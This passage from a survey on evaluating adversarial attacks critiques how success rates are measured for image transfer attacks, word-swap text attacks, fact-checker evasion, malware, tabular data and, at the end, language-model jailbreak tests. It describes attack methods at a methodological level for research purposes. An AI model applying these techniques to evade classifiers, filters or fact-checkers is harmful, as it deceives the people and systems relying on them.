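| PGD with momentum | about 12 | about 18 |
| Fast gradient sign method | close to 16 | about 24 |

PGD leaves many values well short of the limit, while the one-step method pushes nearly all of them to the limit. This could explain why the one-step method sometimes transfers better, even though it is weaker when the attacker has full access to the model.

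Chen and colleagues tested whether perturbation size affects transfer by running seven optimization methods on four substitute models and trying the resulting adversarial examples on nine other networks. Methods that produced larger ℓ2 perturbations generally made examples that transferred better. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded larger perturbations improved transfer for every method. When they stopped each attack at a root mean square change of 15, examples from almost all the methods transferred about equally well.

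The last result is less conclusive than it looks. At a size of 15 out of a possible 16, nearly every value is close to its limit, so the attacks have little room to differ. They might differ more at a smaller size.

Zhao and colleagues' data suggest perturbation size is only part of the explanation. They compared PGD with diverse inputs (DI), an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. At the same ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the two had almost the same average pixel error, but DI fooled a DenseNet network on 99.0% of images and PGD on 79.6%. The momentum attack had a clearly larger pixel error than either but fooled the network on only 85.7% of images.

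Still, equal ℓ∞ budgets don't make perturbations equally visible. Zhao and colleagues found that the 23 transfer attacks they tested were easier to see than PGD by nearly all of their five measures of image quality. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both norms, but practice has been slow to change. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) still controls visibility with an ℓ∞ limit alone and leaves a better trade-off between transfer and visibility to future work.

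### Comparing transfer methods on equal terms

Many transfer attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at every step, which takes more computation. Zhao and colleagues show that comparing attacks that use different numbers of copies can reverse their ranking. Variance tuning, which adds noise to the copies, fooled a ResNet-50 on 68.62% of images with 20 copies, while DI, an older attack, fooled it on 65.38% with one. When DI also used 20 copies, its success rate was 76.46%.

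Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with a benchmark called TA-Bench, described in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They used each of ten networks in turn as the substitute and attacked the other nine, with 5,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They compared variance tuning and two other methods with simple baselines that used the same kind of altered copies and the same number of gradient computations. The baselines did better than all three methods, so averaging over the copies probably accounts for most of the reported gains.

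A new method can also look good because researchers combine it with a weak optimizer. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacked networks in TA-Bench, so lower numbers are better for the attacker. NAA is a 2022 attack that disrupts the substitute model's internal features.

| Optimizer | Alone | With NAA |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 91.58% | 72.65% |
| Best combination of known techniques | 42.42% | 42.60% |

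NAA's gain of 19 points disappears when the attacker starts from the stronger optimizer.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than 100 transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, mostly with ResNet-50 as the substitute. They point out that several newer methods do worse than variance tuning with momentum, which averaged 52.7%. One of them, AI-FGTM, averaged 36.3%. But each attack got ten steps, and variance tuning computes about 20 gradients per step while AI-FGTM computes one, so the comparison doesn't show that AI-FGTM is the weaker method, though it may be.

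Wang and colleagues' averages also include success on the substitute model, ResNet-50, and that isn't transfer. With ResNet-50 included, the fast gradient sign method averages 30.3% and the basic iterative method 27.7%, a gap of less than 3 points. Without it, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, a gap of 7 points. The iterative method fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, which raised its average and made its transfer look better than it was.

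### Which images and errors count?

A target model can make errors that the attack didn't cause. Zhao and colleagues used only images that four undefended networks classified correctly, but one adversarially trained target still mislabeled 22.2% of them before any attack. PGD's "success rate" on this target was 22.1%, so it added essentially no errors. The other results were between 21.7% and 26.0%, except for 62.0% from an attack that used an adversarially trained substitute. This fits a warning in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) that transfer depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

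The choice of source images also affects the success rate, as Ozbulak and colleagues argued in 2021. Li and colleagues kept only images that all ten of their networks classified correctly, whereas Chen and colleagues excluded only those the substitute misclassified. The stricter rule probably selects images that are easier to classify and harder to attack, so the two studies' success rates would not be comparable even at the same budget.

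A commercial service's labels may not match those of the test set. For Google Cloud Vision, Zhao and colleagues counted any change in the top label as a success. They could test only 100 images per attack, too few to tell whether the momentum attack's 61% success rate is better than PGD's 55%.

A transfer attacker also has to deliver an actual image, which the target may resize or crop. When Li and colleagues added each target's normal preprocessing, average accuracy under a basic attack rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples in a standard image format before testing them, because rounding can change the result.

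## What replaces norm budgets for text, malware and tabular data?

If an attacker shifts every color value in a photograph by 8/255, the result is still a photograph. Other kinds of data have no equivalent small, harmless change. A text classifier receives words as entry numbers in a vocabulary list, and the entry next to "good" may be an unrelated word. Changing one byte of a program can stop it from running. In a loan application, adding 10 matters far more in the age column than in the income column, and the applicant can't change some columns, such as past defaults.

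For text, malware and tabular data, researchers set rules about which changes an attack may make. The success rate depends on these rules just as it depends on ε for images, but the rules are harder to compare between papers than values of ε.

### Limits on altered text

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts never look identical, so an invisible change has no real equivalent in writing. They sort the limits that papers use into four groups:

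- Semantics: the text must keep its meaning.
- Grammaticality: the attack must not add grammatical errors.
- Overlap: only so many characters or words may change.
- Non-suspicion: a reader must not suspect that someone altered the text.

Not every attacker needs all four. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) explains that a phishing email has to look plausible to its reader as well as evade the spam filter, while someone evading a filter for offensive content mainly needs readers to understand the message.

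For text, the closest equivalent to ℓ0 is the share of words changed, which poorly measures how much the meaning changes. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms, changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in an eight-word film review. This one-word change switched the classifier's output from "negative" to "positive", but it also changed the meaning of the phrase.

To measure how much an attack changes meaning, researchers use a neural network to turn the original and altered words or sentences into vectors, then compute the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. For vectors of length 1, a minimum cosine of s is the same as a maximum ℓ2 distance of √(2 − 2s), so a threshold of 0.5 allows a distance of 1 and a threshold of 0.9 allows about 0.45. The threshold is therefore a norm budget on the vectors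 instead of the raw text, and it limits changes in meaning only as well as the vectors capture meaning.

### Tighter limits, fewer successes

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the original meaning. They collected ten ratings per text, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and wanted an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People asked to judge whether short film reviews were real or altered by a computer were right 69.2% of the time for TextFooler, compared with 50% for guessing.

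They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits, using further surveys to choose the thresholds. They raised the minimum cosine similarity for swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum for whole sentences to 0.98, and required the attack to discard any text with new grammatical errors. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018.

| Texts | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Success rate, before | Success rate, after |
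|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate on short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised the rate only to 11.6%.

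Morris and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. This doesn't establish robustness to all rewording, because strict thresholds probably reject some swaps that preserve both, and a real attacker could rephrase whole sentences.

### Is the search better, or are the rules looser?

TextFooler's inventors had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but the two attacks used different limits. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same limits on short film reviews, GeneticAttack's search did better:

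| Limits | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original limits | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Tightened limits | 10.6% | 12.0% |

The paper gives both 86.6% and 91.1% for TextFooler with its original limits on these reviews. Switching the search changes the success rate by at most 4 points, while switching the limits changes it by more than 80. Under the tightened limits, GeneticAttack's search used about 4,430 queries per text and TextFooler's used only 27, so the low rate doesn't seem to be due to a lack of queries.

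*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) extended this comparison to more searches. A text of W words, each with T possible replacements, has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with five replacements each, that is about 3.7 quadrillion, far too many to try. The table gives success rates on Yelp reviews for three search methods and three sets of permitted replacements, each set with its own source of synonyms and similarity checks. Particle swarm optimization improves and recombines a population of 60 altered texts.

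| Search | Similar word vectors | WordNet synonyms | HowNet synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap words in random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% |
| Greedy: always make the best single swap | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| Particle swarm optimization | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% |

Within a column, the choice of search changes the result by 17 to 24 points. But the crudest search with HowNet synonyms easily beats the best search in the first column, which used about 20,000 queries per success. A paper that introduces both a new search and a new set of permitted swaps can't show which of them caused an improvement.

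*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) argues that the limits in TextAttack, a library for running such attacks, are too strict and its benchmark tasks too easy for meaningful research. Simple rules that swapped in neighboring words without querying the classifier already had substantial success under those limits. The complaint is reasonable for a benchmark of search methods, which needs room for a good search to outperform a simple one, but it doesn't justify accepting texts whose meaning has changed when the purpose is to test a classifier.

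### Do readers still agree with the original label?

Researchers mostly assume that a perturbation within a small budget doesn't change an image's true class, but for text they more often check by asking people to label the altered examples. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants correctly labeled 88.78% of original texts but only 71.86% of altered ones. For five of the nine attacks tested, people also mislabeled more than a quarter of the altered texts.

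Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, compared five label-only attacks. On short film reviews with 50 queries each, all five had the same success rate, 90.66%, because they shared a starting procedure. The share of words they changed ranged from 14.03% for the new attack, LBA, to 30.95%. TextFooler changed only 11.39%, but it succeeded on just 13.69% of the reviews, so its average covers mostly reviews that were easy to attack. Guo and colleagues left it out of the comparison for that reason.

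LBA's success rate was 93.57% with 100 queries. Ten volunteers then labeled a sample of the altered reviews, and their labels matched the originals 70.4% of the time for LBA and 62.8% to 67.5% for the other four attacks. Counting every mismatch as a failed attack would reduce LBA's success rate to about 66%. That estimate is somewhat too low, because people also mislabel some unaltered reviews.

Counting changed words is even less useful when a language model rewrites the whole sentence. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to rewrite 400 false claims so that they would get past automated fact-checkers, which compared each claim with fixed evidence. One claim dated a 2007 film to 2010. A rewrite corrected the date to 2007, which changed the fact-checker's verdict. The usual success rate counts this as a successful attack, even though the rewrite no longer contains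 the false date. *AtomEval* therefore also reports a stricter rate that requires the rewrite to keep the original false claim. Both rates use only claims that the fact-checker had correctly rejected.

| Rewrite and fact-checker | Language model | Any changed verdict | Also similar to the original | Also fluent | False claim kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details removed, Gemma | Mistral-7B | 78.40% | 32.00% | 48.00% | 0.27% |
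| Details removed, Gemma | GPT-4.1 | 41.07% | 40.27% | 20.53% | 2.13% |
| Complex rewrite, BERT | Mistral-7B | 90.03% | 60.73% | 89.43% | 15.11% |
| Complex rewrite, BERT | GPT-4.1 | 57.10% | 55.29% | 56.19% | 51.66% |

The 0.27% is one claim out of 375, and it is an extreme case because removing details often removes the one that made the claim false. The complex rewrites are more informative. Mistral-7B looks much stronger than GPT-4.1 by the usual success rate, but GPT-4.1 is much stronger when the rewrite must preserve the false claim. Ordinary similarity and fluency filters would not have revealed this reversal.

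The stricter rate comes from a program whose verdicts matched those of human judges on 87.5% of 400 rewrites. The judges rejected as invalid about a fifth of the rewrites that the program accepted, so some figures in the last column may still be too high.

### Malware that must still work

An altered malicious program is useful to an attacker only if it still does its job. If it behaves as before, its true class is still malware, however many bytes have changed. Researchers can therefore allow large changes, provided they use only edits that should preserve the program's behavior, such as adding content it never uses. The budget is then the number of edits or added bytes. In their work on malicious PDF files, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add keywords but not remove them, because removal could damage the file, and measured distance by the number of keywords added.

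Such a rule can change the result completely. Suppose a detector computes

score = 3a − b − c − d − 0.5

where each letter is 1 if the program has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and a positive score means "malware". A program with only feature a scores 2.5. Under a plain ℓ0 budget, removing a is enough, so the distance is 1. If the program needs a to work, the attacker has to add b, c and d instead, which takes three edits. With a budget of two edits, the attack succeeds under the first rule and fails under the second.

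If the attacker can add only b and c, the score never falls below 0.5, and no adversarial example exists at any budget. The sanity test that an unbounded attack should reach 100% therefore doesn't apply to malware, because a lower rate may result from the limits on what the attacker can add rather than from a failed search.

Researchers also have to check that the altered program still works, for example by running it and the original in an isolated environment and comparing what they do. An attack that changes only the detector's list of features skips this check, and there may be no working program with the features it found. A test run can also miss faults in code that didn't run.

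### Weighting the columns of a table

Rescaling every column to the same range stops income from swamping age, but it still treats all columns as equally noticeable. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider a bank customer who enters false information to get a loan. An expert who reviews the application will look hard at the income and hardly at all at the number of pets. They give each column j a weight vⱼ for how closely an expert would check it, and measure a perturbation r by

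√((v₁r₁)² + (v₂r₂)² + … )

Suppose income has a weight of 0.9 and number of pets a weight of 0.1. An increase of 0.2 in rescaled income has a plain ℓ2 size of 0.2 and a weighted size of 0.18. An increase of 0.6 in the rescaled number of pets has a plain size of 0.6 and a weighted size of 0.06. The change in pets is therefore three times as large as the change in income under the plain norm, but a third as large under the weighted norm.

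Their attack, LowProFool, minimizes a sum of the classifier's loss and the weighted size. They compared it with DeepFool, which minimizes the plain size, on four sets of credit data:

| Data | Success, LowProFool / DeepFool | Plain size | Weighted size |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% / 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% / 99.6% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
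| Australian Credit | 96.8% / 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% / 99.6% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

Each attack produces the smallest perturbations under the measure it minimizes. These sizes are averaged over successful attempts only, which matters most for the credit card data, where LowProFool failed most often.

The weights are a rough guess, because Ballet and colleagues based them on the strength of each column's correlation with the correct label rather than on expert judgment. They kept every value within the range found in the data, but they dropped columns whose categories have no natural order and treated whole numbers as continuous, so an altered application could contain a value such as 1.4 pets. A weight also only penalizes a change and doesn't rule it out. Columns that the applicant can't change need a separate rule, as do columns that depend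 on each other, such as a total and its parts.

### Success rates in tests of language models

Researchers now also report attack success rates for language models, where success usually means that the model complied with a harmful request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that such rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. One published comparison of 89% with 31% fails the first condition, because the higher figure allowed 392 attempts per request and the lower one allowed a single attempt. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The second condition can fail because the answers are often judged by another model, which makes mistakes. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the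 judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each and reports rates of 46% and 60% on average. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,442 answers checked by people, found that standard automated judges significantly overestimate attack success and can do little better than chance under the conditions of such tests. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.
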